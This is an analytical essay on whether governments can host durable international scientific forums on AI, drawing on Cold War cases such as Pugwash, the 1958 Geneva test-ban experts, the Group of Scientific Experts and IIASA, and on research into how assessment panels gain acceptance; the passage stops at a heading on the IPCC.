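# Can states host lasting scientific forums on artificial intelligence?

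## What is a scientific forum, and what does a state do when it hosts one?

A scientific forum is a body or recurring meeting in which experts assess evidence or set research priorities together. It does not make rules. In recent years, several governments and the United Nations have founded such forums for artificial intelligence (AI). Governments need evidence about AI that their partners and rivals will also accept, but the people who know most about it work in rival countries and for competing companies.

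Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly statistical survey of AI, suggests how scattered knowledge of the field is. Companies produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025. The United States accounted for 59 notable models that year and China for 35, while China's share of the hundred most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing basic facts about several of their largest systems, such as the size of the training data. A panel made up only of Americans or only of academics would start with large gaps in its knowledge.

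Climate science is the usual model for pooling evidence across borders, but it fits AI imperfectly. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which followed a workshop of the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University, observed that official scientific reports have traditionally relied on peer-reviewed papers and on data from member states. AI researchers often publish outside peer review, and firms guard their newest results. Governments also want clear evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* put this difficulty near the centre of its findings in July 2026.

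### Four kinds of forum

The most useful way to distinguish forums is by what they produce. An assessment panel reviews existing research and reports on what is known, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. A conference that sets research priorities, such as the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in Singapore (the Singapore Exchange), produces an agreed list of questions worth working on. Unofficial dialogues, such as the Pugwash conferences of Eastern and Western scientists during the Cold War, mainly produce personal contacts and ideas that participants take home, so they may leave little on paper. A joint research institute employs researchers from several countries to do new work together, as the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria did with Americans and Soviets.

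A host must provide different things for each of these products. An assessment panel can manage with writers, reviewers and a small office. A joint institute for AI would also need computing power and access to companies' models. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) outlined one body of each kind. They expected their assessment panel to struggle with limited scientific knowledge and with politics. They worried that companies would withhold their models from the research project, which they likened to the particle physics laboratory CERN, and that the project might draw safety researchers away from the firms where they could do the most good.

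Ho and colleagues distinguished both from a third proposed organisation, which would do a regulator's work by setting standards and perhaps monitoring compliance. The European Union's AI Office, for instance, regulates the AI market across the Union. National AI safety institutes are harder to classify. Britain, the United States and Japan set up the first of them in 2023 and 2024 to test advanced systems, and *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that none of the three had regulatory powers. Each is still part of one government, so it is not a forum, though it can join or staff one.

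Summits of leaders are different again. The series that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris brought together ministers, heads of government and company executives, and typically produced a declaration or a pledge. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, credit the first two meetings with the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI and with voluntary commitments from leading companies. Their account is favourable and drew on a workshop with the summits' organisers. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) is more critical. It argues that summits build momentum but that their discussions never get precise enough for scientific work, and it favours NeurIPS, a large academic conference, for that role. The two judgements are compatible, because the leaders at Bletchley commissioned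 the International AI Safety Report rather than weighing the evidence on AI risk themselves. A group of 96 experts then produced the report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

### What the host supplies, and why people come

The host state is the government that supplies a forum's place, staff, money or legal protection. It may only lend a hall, or it may also pay for a secretariat, the permanent staff who organise meetings and prepare documents. It may also decide whom to invite and who controls the text. For the safety report, the British government set the procedures on its own and gave the chair full editorial control. The Swiss government's *Switzerland's good offices* describes a similar range of roles in peace diplomacy, from providing a conference venue to mediating between the parties.

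None of this helps unless the people a state invites attend. Convening capacity is the state's ability to get them to attend, and it has several sources.

The plainest thing a host state provides is money, and meetings require only modest sums. When US vice-president JD Vance met Iranian officials at the Swiss resort of Bürgenstock, Qatar paid for the venue, which its sovereign wealth fund owns, and Switzerland paid for security, according to Swissinfo's *Why does Switzerland host peace talks?* The Swiss foreign ministry's peace and human rights division gets roughly 2% of the country's budget for international cooperation. Technical staff cost far more. Araujo and colleagues put the British AI safety institute's funding at £100 million until 2030 and the American institute's at $10 million for 2024/2025.

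Experts also come for access to decision-makers, since few busy people will write a report that no minister reads. The host's scientific reputation attracts them too, because it leads them to expect that the other participants will be worth meeting. Britain could offer both in 2023. Velasco and colleagues note that the early summits benefited from hosts with expertise in AI safety, and warn that later hosts may have less.

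Neutrality, by contrast, removes a reason to refuse an invitation. Sabina Stein, a mediation specialist at the Swiss technical university ETH Zurich, told Swissinfo that Switzerland's military neutrality builds trust because the country "has no vested interest in any particular outcome". Small mediators in general seem to have this advantage. *Comparing Qatari and Norwegian Models of Small State Conflict* cites research that finds parties see them as more credible and legitimate than big states, though they lack hard power. But neutrality has limits. Russia refused to attend the Swiss summit on Ukraine in June 2024, and China stayed away too. Stein concedes that talks sometimes need pressure, which Switzerland is neither able nor willing to apply.

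An invitation from a government that controls a big market, a strong army or the supply of advanced chips is hard to turn down, and other governments will send someone just to find out what the host wants. But the same power makes rivals suspicious. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so a Chinese researcher invited by Washington, and the researcher's employer, have good reason to wonder what the meeting is for. It is therefore very hard for one host to be both powerful and neutral. Funding can also cause trouble if the guests conclude that whoever pays for the secretariat steers the draft.

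Pouget and colleagues ran into these conflicts when they looked for a permanent home for a yearly report on advanced AI. They wanted a host with competence, independence, global inclusiveness and what they called robustness, meaning that political or commercial disputes would not distort the work. Three candidates came out as follows:

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Inclusiveness |
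| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network of AI safety institutes | uncertain | mixed | strong | weak |
| OECD, a club of 38 mostly wealthy states | strong | mixed | mixed | mixed |
| International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies | uncertain | strong | mixed | strong |

Pouget and colleagues describe their 2024 ratings as rough first impressions, but the pattern is unsurprising. The candidate with the best record of technical reports is seen as a club of rich nations, and the one with the fewest geopolitical liabilities depends on project funding.

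By deciding who may join a forum, a host may also settle a good part of its agenda. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) coded fifteen international AI bodies and agreements by whom they admit and what they emphasise. Their index adds up the weight that a founding text gives to sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracts the weight it gives to rights and safety. The four arrangements that require shared values for entry score between −1.5 and −1, while the four that admit any state score between 0 and +2. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the study picked prominent cases instead of sampling, and two of the four open arrangements are Chinese initiatives.

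### Official talks, unofficial talks and the individual expert

Diplomats call official meetings between government representatives "track one". "Track two" talks are unofficial meetings of private experts, who may report back to their governments. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "track two" in the early 1980s, according to Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015), but the practice was already old. In "track 1.5" talks, officials meet with private experts and speak only for themselves.

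One mixed dialogue between Americans and Chinese, on nuclear weapons, ran from 2004 until 2019. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, two research organisations ran it in turn and brought together think-tank experts, retired officials, and serving officials and officers. Such meetings are useful because people can depart from their government's position without committing anyone. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), adds that they can keep a channel open when official talks break down. But nobody present can agree to anything on a state's behalf, so ideas have to reach officials afterwards, through confidential briefings, memos or public articles. USIP's specialists think the dialogues work best with some such link to formal policy. Both organisations write as practitioners. They don't count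 the dialogues that produced no result, and they mostly cite successes, such as the unofficial talks that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization.

Scientific forums borrow two devices from this world. One is service in a personal capacity, which means that an expert takes part as an individual, without instructions from a government or employer. Guterres announced in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the forty members of the UN's scientific panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) serve on these terms. Their usual employers still pay their salaries, and Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the forty hold their main jobs at big American technology firms.

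The other device is the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute that formulated it. Participants may use what they hear, but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of anyone else present. Chatham House treats the Rule as a middle option, since an organiser who wants more secrecy can hold a meeting off the record. The workshop behind Pouget and colleagues' paper met under the Rule, so the paper reports what "one workshop participant" said about industry's interest in sharing data. The Rule suits a dialogue but works less well for an assessment panel, because readers cannot check a claim when its source is withheld. A panel that hears experts in private therefore still needs evidence it can cite.

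### What counts as lasting

A forum can go on existing as a website and a letterhead. Four tests give "lasting" a stricter meaning:

1. The forum keeps producing its work on schedule.
2. It survives a change of government in the host state.
3. It survives the hostility or departure of a major power.
4. It keeps active participants from rival blocs, that is, from groups of states in strategic competition (East and West in the Cold War, today chiefly the United States and China with their partners).

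The schedule in the first test is the one the forum sets for itself. The IPCC takes five to seven years to complete a round of reports and is not considered to have collapsed during that time, but a body that promises a yearly report and skips two years is in trouble.

A forum can pass the third test by failing the fourth, because one that never admits the powers that might quarrel is at little risk from a quarrel. Pouget and colleagues rated the network of safety institutes strong on robustness partly because its membership was limited, and weak on inclusiveness because its members were few and mostly wealthy. The UN AI Panel's members include nominees from Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, and their terms run until February 2029. That breadth is a good start, but the fourth test also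 requires members to be active, which means drafting, reviewing and attending.

Most of the AI bodies are also too young to judge confidently. A body that has not been through a change of government in its host state has not yet faced the second test.

The four tests measure only whether a forum lasts, so whether governments use its results needs separate evidence. Oweke argues that a panel completely isolated from governments can become irrelevant to them, and such a panel might still publish on schedule for decades. A study can also have influence without a lasting forum. The British government commissioned the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change, and published it in 2006. It had no standing international body behind it, but Pouget and colleagues note that the UN took it up in its own work.

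The table below lists the main AI bodies as of early December 2026. Velasco and colleagues date the launch of the Global Partnership on AI to 2018, when France and Canada started the initiative, while Guey and colleagues date it to 2020, when a wider group of founding members joined. The United Nations dates the UN AI Panel from the General Assembly's resolution, about half a year before the members took their seats.

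| Body | Host | Founded | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | OECD (current host) | 2018 or 2020 | Expert reports on a range of AI issues |
| International AI Safety Report | British government | November 2023 | Review of research on general-purpose AI; interim version May 2024, first full report 2025 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | United States (first convener) | November 2024 | Technical cooperation among national institutes |
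| Singapore Exchange | Singapore | 2025 | Singapore Consensus on research priorities |
| UN AI Panel | United Nations | 26 August 2025 | Annual report; preliminary report 1 July 2026, next due for May 2027 |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | China (Shanghai) | July 2026 | Intergovernmental cooperation; stated aims are wider access to AI and capacity-building |

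## What did forums of rival scientists achieve in the Cold War?

The Cold War record of scientists from hostile states working together is much longer than that of today's AI bodies, and four cases are worth examining in detail. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, were private meetings about nuclear weapons. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva in 1958, on government orders, to work out how to detect nuclear tests. The Group of Scientific Experts took up the same problem in 1976 and worked on it for twenty years. IIASA, a joint research institute near Vienna, was founded in 1972. Of the four, only the Conference of Experts failed outright, although it reached agreement within eight weeks.

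### Pugwash

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto about the danger of the hydrogen bomb. Albert Einstein and nine others had also signed it. The manifesto called on scientists to meet and discuss the problem. India was the first choice of host. According to Thinkers Lodge's *Our History*, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru was very keen on the conference and offered hospitality. The organisers planned to meet in New Delhi in December 1956, but they called the meeting off when the Suez crisis broke out.

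Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel magnate, had offered in 1955 to pay for a conference. According to McMaster University's *There are many advantages in holding the meeting in Canada*, his only condition was that the scientists come to his birthplace, the small town of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. The physicist Joseph Rotblat advised Russell to accept. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, count 22 scientists from ten countries at the meeting in July 1957. One of the 22 was actually a Harvard lawyer, and the organisers left a twenty-third participant, the left-leaning Australian physicist Eric Burhop, off the official list to make the meeting look more centrist.

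Eaton's money soon became a problem. He called for friendship with the Soviet Union, compared the FBI to the Gestapo on American television and presented the scientists' conferences as part of his own programme. The Ford Foundation refused to fund a planned conference, partly because of his politics and partly because it assumed he was already paying for everything. In September 1960 the American organisers wrote to the newspapers that Eaton would be only a guest from then on. Their Soviet colleagues, who thought highly of him, had argued for a gentler approach.

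By then Pugwash had other sources of money. A private Austrian foundation paid most of the cost of the 1958 and 1959 conferences in Austria, whose government wanted the country to become a hub of nuclear diplomacy. In the 1960s the host country's national science academy paid for each meeting. So no single state hosted Pugwash for long, and none could close it by cutting off funds. However, the academies were not entirely independent. Kraft and colleagues point out that in China, Czechoslovakia and West Germany the scientific institutions also acted as go-betweens with the government.

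A small committee decided whom to invite to the Pugwash conferences. From 1958 it had nine members, three each from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. Attendance rose to 175 at the London conference of 1962, and 223 people from 47 countries came to Munich in 1977. All were supposed to attend in a personal capacity, but Communist governments sent official delegations, and Moscow had a say in what its delegates did. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist whose *Unarmed Forces* (1999) draws on Soviet archives, singles out a 1972 report in which the head of the Soviet group, Mikhail Millionshchikov, tried to justify continued government support (*Article Review Forum No. 852*, Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019). Washington interfered too. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade scientists on the advisory board of the US arms control agency to pursue bilateral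 contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

Whether the conferences changed policy is much harder to establish. British Pugwash's *Pugwash history* credits them with contributing to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* also argues that scientists working across borders influenced Soviet and American policy, including on the test ban, and its reviewer in Physics Today found the argument powerful. But Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, attributes the timing of the treaty to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which pushed both governments towards a deal after years of negotiation had produced nothing. Both accounts could be true, since a frightened government may adopt an idea that its scientists have already explained, but the crisis would account for the timing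 even without Pugwash.

The case that these forums influenced policy is stronger for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited each superpower to two missile-defence sites. American scientists had come to think such defences were dangerous because if one side could shoot down some incoming missiles, the other would build more. Each side would also be tempted to strike first in a crisis, because its defences would then face only a weakened retaliation. According to von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, the Americans argued in talks with Soviet scientists in 1964 that missile defence would fail against a determined enemy and speed up the arms race, and they proposed a treaty to limit it.

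*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022), a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines Evangelista's evidence link by link. The first link is well supported. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, and two Americans who knew him credited the meetings in between. Many of these were smaller meetings outside the main conferences, but Pugwash probably deserves credit for them too, because Soviet and American scientists had almost no opportunity to talk about nuclear policy before it existed.

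Soviet participants had connections to the leadership, but little evidence survives that anyone put the case for limiting missile defence directly to Brezhnev or his colleagues. Supervision may have helped the arguments reach them, since officials followed the discussions. Political leaders noticed when a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defence at a conference in 1967. The leaders may also have had their own reasons to sign a treaty. They wanted an arms-control success, and if they already believed that missile defence would not work, they were giving up very little.

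The case study rates that explanation about as likely as Evangelista's, on which the scientists' advice was crucial. Yet it also calls the treaty a big win for unofficial diplomacy, and one commenter reasonably asked how the two judgements fit together. Kraft and colleagues are more guarded, saying that Pugwash arguably affected the climate of opinion in which governments made policy and may have affected policy directly. Its influence is hard to assess because many of the relevant documents are still secret and, as Rubinson (2019) notes in *Pugwash literature review*, the meetings were private. Pugwash did change the minds of some influential scientists, but this evidence seems to me too weak to support the claim that it changed a treaty. I would put the chance that it did at about even.

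Pugwash has proved durable. It shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat in 1995, and its national groups were still active when Rethinking Security published *Pugwash dialogue across divides* in 2025.

### The Conference of Experts and the earthquakes

Dwight Eisenhower refused to open political talks on a test ban until scientists had agreed on a way to catch cheats. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had dismissed technical talks as a stalling tactic, but he accepted them in May 1958. The governments chose the scientists. The American team included Ernest Lawrence, who opposed a test ban; Robert Bacher, a moderate supporter; and James Fisk, the chairman, who passed for neutral. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told reporters that he saw no need to give the team political guidance.

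Eight countries took part. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a declassified CIA article by Scoville, describes a single Western team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, and separate delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. Scoville thought the meeting was really between the Soviet Union and the West.

The experts held thirty sessions in Geneva between 1 July and 21 August 1958. They agreed that a network of control posts could detect sound waves, seismic waves and radio signals from an explosion and collect radioactive debris. If a signal looked suspicious, an international control body could send inspectors to the site. Underground tests were the hardest to detect, because a small explosion resembles an earthquake on a seismograph. This difficulty determined how many posts the network would need and how small an explosion it could detect. The experts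 had seismic recordings from only one underground explosion, an American test called Rainier with a force of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT). They still declared "a workable and effective control system" technically feasible. Eisenhower accepted their conclusions on 22 August and promised to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, which opened on 31 October.

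By then the United States had finished a new series of tests, Hardtack II. Five of its underground explosions produced strong seismic waves, raising the number of useful recordings from one to six. They suggested that small explosions were considerably harder to identify than the experts had thought. Fisk told senior officials that the new data were much more reliable than Rainier's, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. American negotiators presented the data in Geneva in early January 1959. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider them and did not send their seismologists back until November.

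What followed was an argument about a line on a graph. Both sides wanted to know what seismic magnitude (M) an explosion of a given force in kilotons (Y) would produce. The American scientists used all their measurements. The Soviet scientists excluded the smaller explosions and recalculated some of the magnitudes. Their seismologist Yurii Riznichenko also wanted to throw out every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the blast, on the grounds that readings from that zone were unreliable. Barth gives the results:

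| | Formula | Magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion | Earthquakes per year above that magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American scientists | M = 3.65 + log Y | 3.65 | 25,000 |
| Soviet scientists | M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y | 4.2 | 3,000 |

The two formulas give the same answer at about 45 kilotons, so the disagreement mattered mostly for small explosions. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, and a difference of half a unit of magnitude meant roughly eight times as many natural events among which a cheating state could hide a test. The 1958 report had put the number of such events at 10,000. The Americans now argued that monitoring would be much harder than the report implied, while the Soviets argued that it would be easier.

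The American and Soviet scientists also disagreed about a new American theory that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which might weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 300. One Soviet scientist answered that a cavity might strengthen the signal. Hans Bethe, an American physicist who strongly supported arms control, defended the muffling theory, which suggests that the Americans were not merely looking for excuses. But on every disputed point, the scientists divided by nationality.

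Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own claims, or that Washington had instructed its team to disagree. The science was uncertain enough for honest people to read the data in whatever way suited their government. The conference's format made things worse, because it had produced a single report and then dissolved, with no procedure for revising its findings. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet team, treated the report as binding, and said that although the Bible was open to many interpretations, their joint text was not.

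The scientists returned the problem to the diplomats unsolved, and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests. Countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next thirty years. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor such tests about as well as governments had wanted in 1963. The optimists of 1958 had therefore been right about what was achievable, though they had based that conclusion on a single explosion.

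### Twenty years of rehearsals

After yet another expert meeting in July 1973, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, concluded that occasional gatherings would never lead to concrete results (Console, 2025, *The GSE Story*). They wanted a continuous process with a clear political mandate and a consistent agenda. On 22 July 1976 the multilateral disarmament conference in Geneva agreed to set up the Group of Scientific Experts.

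No state fully hosted the Group. It belonged to a conference of governments and met once or twice a year in the UN's Palais des Nations. Sweden and Norway supplied much of the continuity. Dahlman still chaired the Group at its thirty-second session in the summer of 1991 (Conference on Disarmament, 1991). Frode Ringdal was its scientific secretary for all twenty years, and for most of that time he also directed NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic research centre. Over fifty countries took part at some point. They worked by consensus, which gave each country a veto but also meant that none had to fear being outvoted on a question that affected national security.

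The Group's task was to work out how countries could pool seismic data well enough to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. It began with reports in 1978 and 1979 and then held three technical tests. The first took place in 1984, and the Group reported on the second in March 1992. For the third, which went into full operation on 1 January 1995, stations around the world sent their recordings to an international data centre. The centre processed them and sent the results to the participants. Each test showed the members what worked and gave them a revised design to try next. This was a great advantage over 1958 and 1959, when the two sides had no monitoring system to try out and argued about what one could detect.

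It probably also helped that a complete test ban was a distant prospect for much of this period. In 1959, a revised estimate of the number of earthquakes could sink a treaty that diplomats were negotiating in the same city. Seismologists in 1984 did not face that risk, so they could admit a weakness in the network without giving the other side's negotiators an argument. That first test went ahead even though relations between Washington and Moscow were bad enough for the Reagan administration to have pulled out of IIASA.

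When governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, a design for monitoring it was ready. The treaty's monitoring system combines seismic stations with sensors for radioactivity, low-frequency sound in the air and sound in the oceans. Seismic monitoring was the most developed of these, in large part because of the Group's work. The experimental data centre kept running for several years while the permanent one took over. Of the four forums, this one contributed most clearly to a treaty, although the Group had to wait two decades for governments to want the result.

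### IIASA

IIASA began as American foreign policy. In 1966 Lyndon Johnson's White House wanted to build "bridges" to the Soviet bloc, and one idea was an institute to study problems common to industrial societies, such as pollution and traffic. McGeorge Bundy, the president of the Ford Foundation, explored the idea with Jermen Gvishiani, a senior Soviet science official and the prime minister's son-in-law. The fullest account is *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998). McDonald, who worked at IIASA, relied mainly on American documents, so the account is less complete on the Soviet side.

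The main obstacle was East Germany, which the Soviet Union wanted to include but the United States did not recognise as a state. In June 1968 the Soviets, Poles and East Germans pulled out of a planning meeting at the University of Sussex at the last moment. The negotiators got round the problem by making scientific organisations the members, so the US National Academy of Sciences could sit on a council with an East German academy without Washington recognising East Germany. This arrangement also kept the Soviet foreign ministry largely uninvolved, which gave Gvishiani more freedom. Everyone understood that the members' independence from their governments was partly a fiction. At a "completely informal and unofficial" meeting in London in 1970, all four negotiators confirmed for the record that they could speak for their governments.

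Austria was not an obvious choice of host. When Bundy's team asked American academics where they would like to work, Vienna came near the bottom, and the Americans preferred London or Paris. The Soviets liked Vienna because it was neutral, nearby and cheap, and had few strikes. Money and legal form seem to have settled the matter. Austria offered a site at Laxenburg, outside Vienna, with enough funding to make it much cheaper than a French one. It also offered exemptions from taxes and customs duties. France would have granted similar privileges only under a formal agreement between governments, which neither the United States nor West Germany would sign while East Germany had a member in the institute. Even so, the vote for Laxenburg in September 1972 was divided.

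Twelve organisations founded IIASA in London the following month. The negotiators had agreed that the American and Soviet members would each pay a third of a budget of about $3 million, and the others would share the rest. The first director was an American, Howard Raiffa of Harvard, and Gvishiani chaired the council. The voting rules gave each bloc an effective veto, although the council nearly always decided by consensus. To limit suspicion, the institute avoided military subjects and did no confidential research. Raiffa kept no secret files, never locked his office, and tolerated staff members who were probably working for intelligence services.

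Recruiting good people was the director's hardest job. At first, Raiffa could choose Soviet researchers only from a list that Moscow supplied, and some early appointments went disastrously. He gave everyone fixed-term contracts so that mistakes would not be permanent. The restricted list was gone by the end of his three years, and directors later began to ask for specific people. Laxenburg attracted Eastern scientists with better pay and much more freedom than they had at home, while Westerners came mainly for the research. The National Academy topped up some American salaries, which would otherwise have been lower than in the United States.

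In 1981 a British magazine accused IIASA's Soviet secretary of spying. He denied it, but resigned and went home. The new Reagan administration was turning from building ties with Moscow to putting pressure on it, and it cut IIASA from the budget, citing other priorities, poor research and a lack of Soviet reciprocity. Congress restored the money, but the administration removed it again the next year, adding national security to its reasons. In March 1982 the president's science adviser confirmed the withdrawal of all support and also mentioned martial law in Poland. The National Academy gave notice that it would leave IIASA at the end of the year.

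Since the members were not governments, a different American organisation could take the seat. A group of IIASA supporters, including Raiffa, persuaded the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society, to take it from 1 January 1983. The academy raised $1.15 million from private sources in the first year, or 57% of the American dues. The Soviet member went on paying $1.92 million, but it had nearly left too. The Soviet government had decided to leave in 1982 because it saw no reason to pay if the US government did not. Gvishiani got party officials to help him win over his new boss, who then persuaded Yuri Andropov, still head of the KGB at the time, that the Soviet Union should stay.

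Britain had the same option but did not manage to use it. When the Royal Society left, another British body agreed to take its place but could not find the money, and British membership lapsed. A seat held outside government was of little use without someone to pay for it. Why the Royal Society left is disputed. Donella Meadows, a systems scientist and a sharp critic of the American decision, wrote that Reagan had talked Margaret Thatcher into it. The Royal Society cited the American withdrawal and the weakness of the research plan, but later took back the second reason.

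The American Academy held on for years with too little money. From 1984 Washington allowed funding for individual projects, but security reviews made each application take more than a year. After other members had begun to cut their own payments, the council lowered its official contributions to match what the Americans were actually paying. In 1989 the American Academy threatened to give up unless the government restored full support. The Cold War was ending by then, and George H. W. Bush, who wanted a place to study climate change, agreed in December to take part again. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis* dates the return of full government funding to 1992 and the National Academies' return to 2003. Today researchers from over sixty countries work at the institute, according to IIASA's *A systems analysis legacy spanning 50 years*.

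IIASA took a long time to affect policy. In 1974 its council rejected even a summer exercise on the law of the sea negotiations because it seemed too political, but twenty years later it readily supported research on international environmental negotiations. The best-known example is RAINS, a computer model of acid rain that linked each country's emissions to the damage they did elsewhere in Europe and to the cost of reducing them. Negotiators used it to compare packages of cuts when preparing the 1994 European protocol on sulphur emissions. That success came from a usable tool, whereas McDonald found little evidence that the personal understanding between Eastern and Western colleagues, IIASA's original purpose, systematically reached policymakers in any member country.

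### What the survivors shared

The three forums that lasted all kept their subject matter fairly narrow. The Group stuck to seismology and IIASA stayed away from strategy. Pugwash had a broader subject, but its leaders resisted broad political declarations. When Eaton urged them in 1959 to endorse Khrushchev's call for universal disarmament, the American organiser Eugene Rabinowitch objected that taking sides would remove their only basis for bringing all scientists together.

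A narrow task is not enough to make a forum last, though. The Conference of Experts had the narrowest task of all, but it broke down because a treaty depended directly on its answer. The forums that lasted mostly worked further from decisions, which helped their members keep talking but made it harder to have any influence. The Group came closest to combining influence with continued talks, because it had a tested design to offer when governments were finally ready to use one.

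Both governments also had to tolerate the forum, and each usually wanted something different from it. At IIASA, the Soviets hoped to learn Western management methods, while the Americans hoped that contact would gradually soften the Soviet system. Someone also has to defend such bargains at home. Without Gvishiani's lobbying in Moscow and the American Academy's fundraising, IIASA would probably have lost one or both superpowers in 1982.

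Only two of the three forums had the last common feature, a way for members to stay when their governments left. Pugwash invited individuals, so a government had no membership to cancel, although a Communist government could still keep its scientists at home. IIASA's members were academies, and it was the forum that passed the hardest of the four tests of a lasting forum, because it kept Americans at work despite their own government's hostility. The Group had no such protection and lasted because governments kept sending people.

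This evidence comes from a small and biased sample. Historians study Pugwash because it became famous, and a commenter on *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* objected that a case chosen for its success is weak evidence about the typical dialogue. The author replied that the aim was to learn how much good such a dialogue can do at its best. That is a fair defence, but finding out how often such forums fail would require a list of all the attempts.

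Failed forums seldom have an archive or former members who want to write their history, while successful ones have both, though their histories can be biased. Rotblat's official account of Pugwash played down Eaton's part, and McDonald's history of IIASA came from inside the institute. The Conference of Experts is an exception among the failures because governments cared enough about the dispute to keep verbatim records of the talks that followed the conference. The cancelled meeting in New Delhi and the one at Sussex that the Soviets missed would probably be forgotten if Pugwash and IIASA had not come after them.

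## How do assessment panels win governments' acceptance, and at what cost?

The Group of Scientific Experts' monitoring design was better timed than most scientific advice. Environmental assessment panels have reported to governments often enough since the 1980s that researchers can compare the reports governments used with those they ignored.

### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

The standard account comes from *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), which argues that scientific information influences decisions only if its users see three qualities in it. Relevance (which the paper calls salience) means that the findings bear on a choice the user faces and arrive in time. Credibility means that the science looks sound. Legitimacy means that the process looks fair and took account of the user's concerns.

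Panels have sometimes failed to address governments' interests or to include enough of their scientists. Members of the biodiversity convention were the main audience for the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s, but they largely ignored it because it covered questions that hardly interested them. In the early years of the IPCC, developing countries began to doubt its work because so few of their scientists took part.

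All three qualities are judgements, so they vary with the audience. Cash and colleagues give the example of an American state's geological survey. State officials trust its work on an aquifer because it employs the best geologists and uses peer review, while local landowners may think its geologists don't understand conditions on their land. Few users can check the science themselves, so they judge it by who took part, how the work was done and whether the organisation has been right before.

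The evidence comes from a literature review, workshops with practitioners and four sets of case studies, on water in the American Great Plains, El Niño forecasts, crop research and North Atlantic fisheries. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and water managers chose the questions for a computer model of the aquifer, such as what a cap on pumping would do. Federal and university scientists built the model, and a local water manager and an agricultural adviser acted as go-betweens. Several Texan water districts had no such links, and by the late 1990s they wanted to limit pumping but had no evidence that would convince their own voters. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applies the same framework to health and treats the organisation's staff as go-betweens, which is a reason to care who runs a forum's secretariat.

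Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) describe a larger project, on global assessments, in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*. Their team initially expected a report's content to explain its influence. After a first round of cases, the researchers decided that the contacts between scientists and officials before and after publication mattered more. One of the book's nine case studies examines why global climate and biodiversity assessments had much less influence in India than in rich countries.

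Improving a panel's relevance, credibility or fairness can weaken one of the others. If officials help to choose the questions, the answers will be more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped them. Excluding officials protects credibility but makes the scientists more likely to answer questions that don't matter to governments. Inviting more countries makes the process fairer but can make the question less clear. These conflicts aren't inevitable, because adding scientists from developing countries to a panel dominated by rich countries can improve all three qualities at once if the new members contribute knowledge the others lack.

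Cash and colleagues also claim that each quality has a threshold below which users reject the findings. I find this less convincing than the trade-offs, because they don't say where the thresholds lie and they add that these shift over time. One can therefore explain almost any ignored report afterwards by saying that it fell short somewhere. Clark and colleagues say their own work explores propositions instead of testing them. Two of their case studies also attribute much of the growing influence of climate and acid rain assessments to changes in politics, which no panel controls.

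### How the IPCC writes a report

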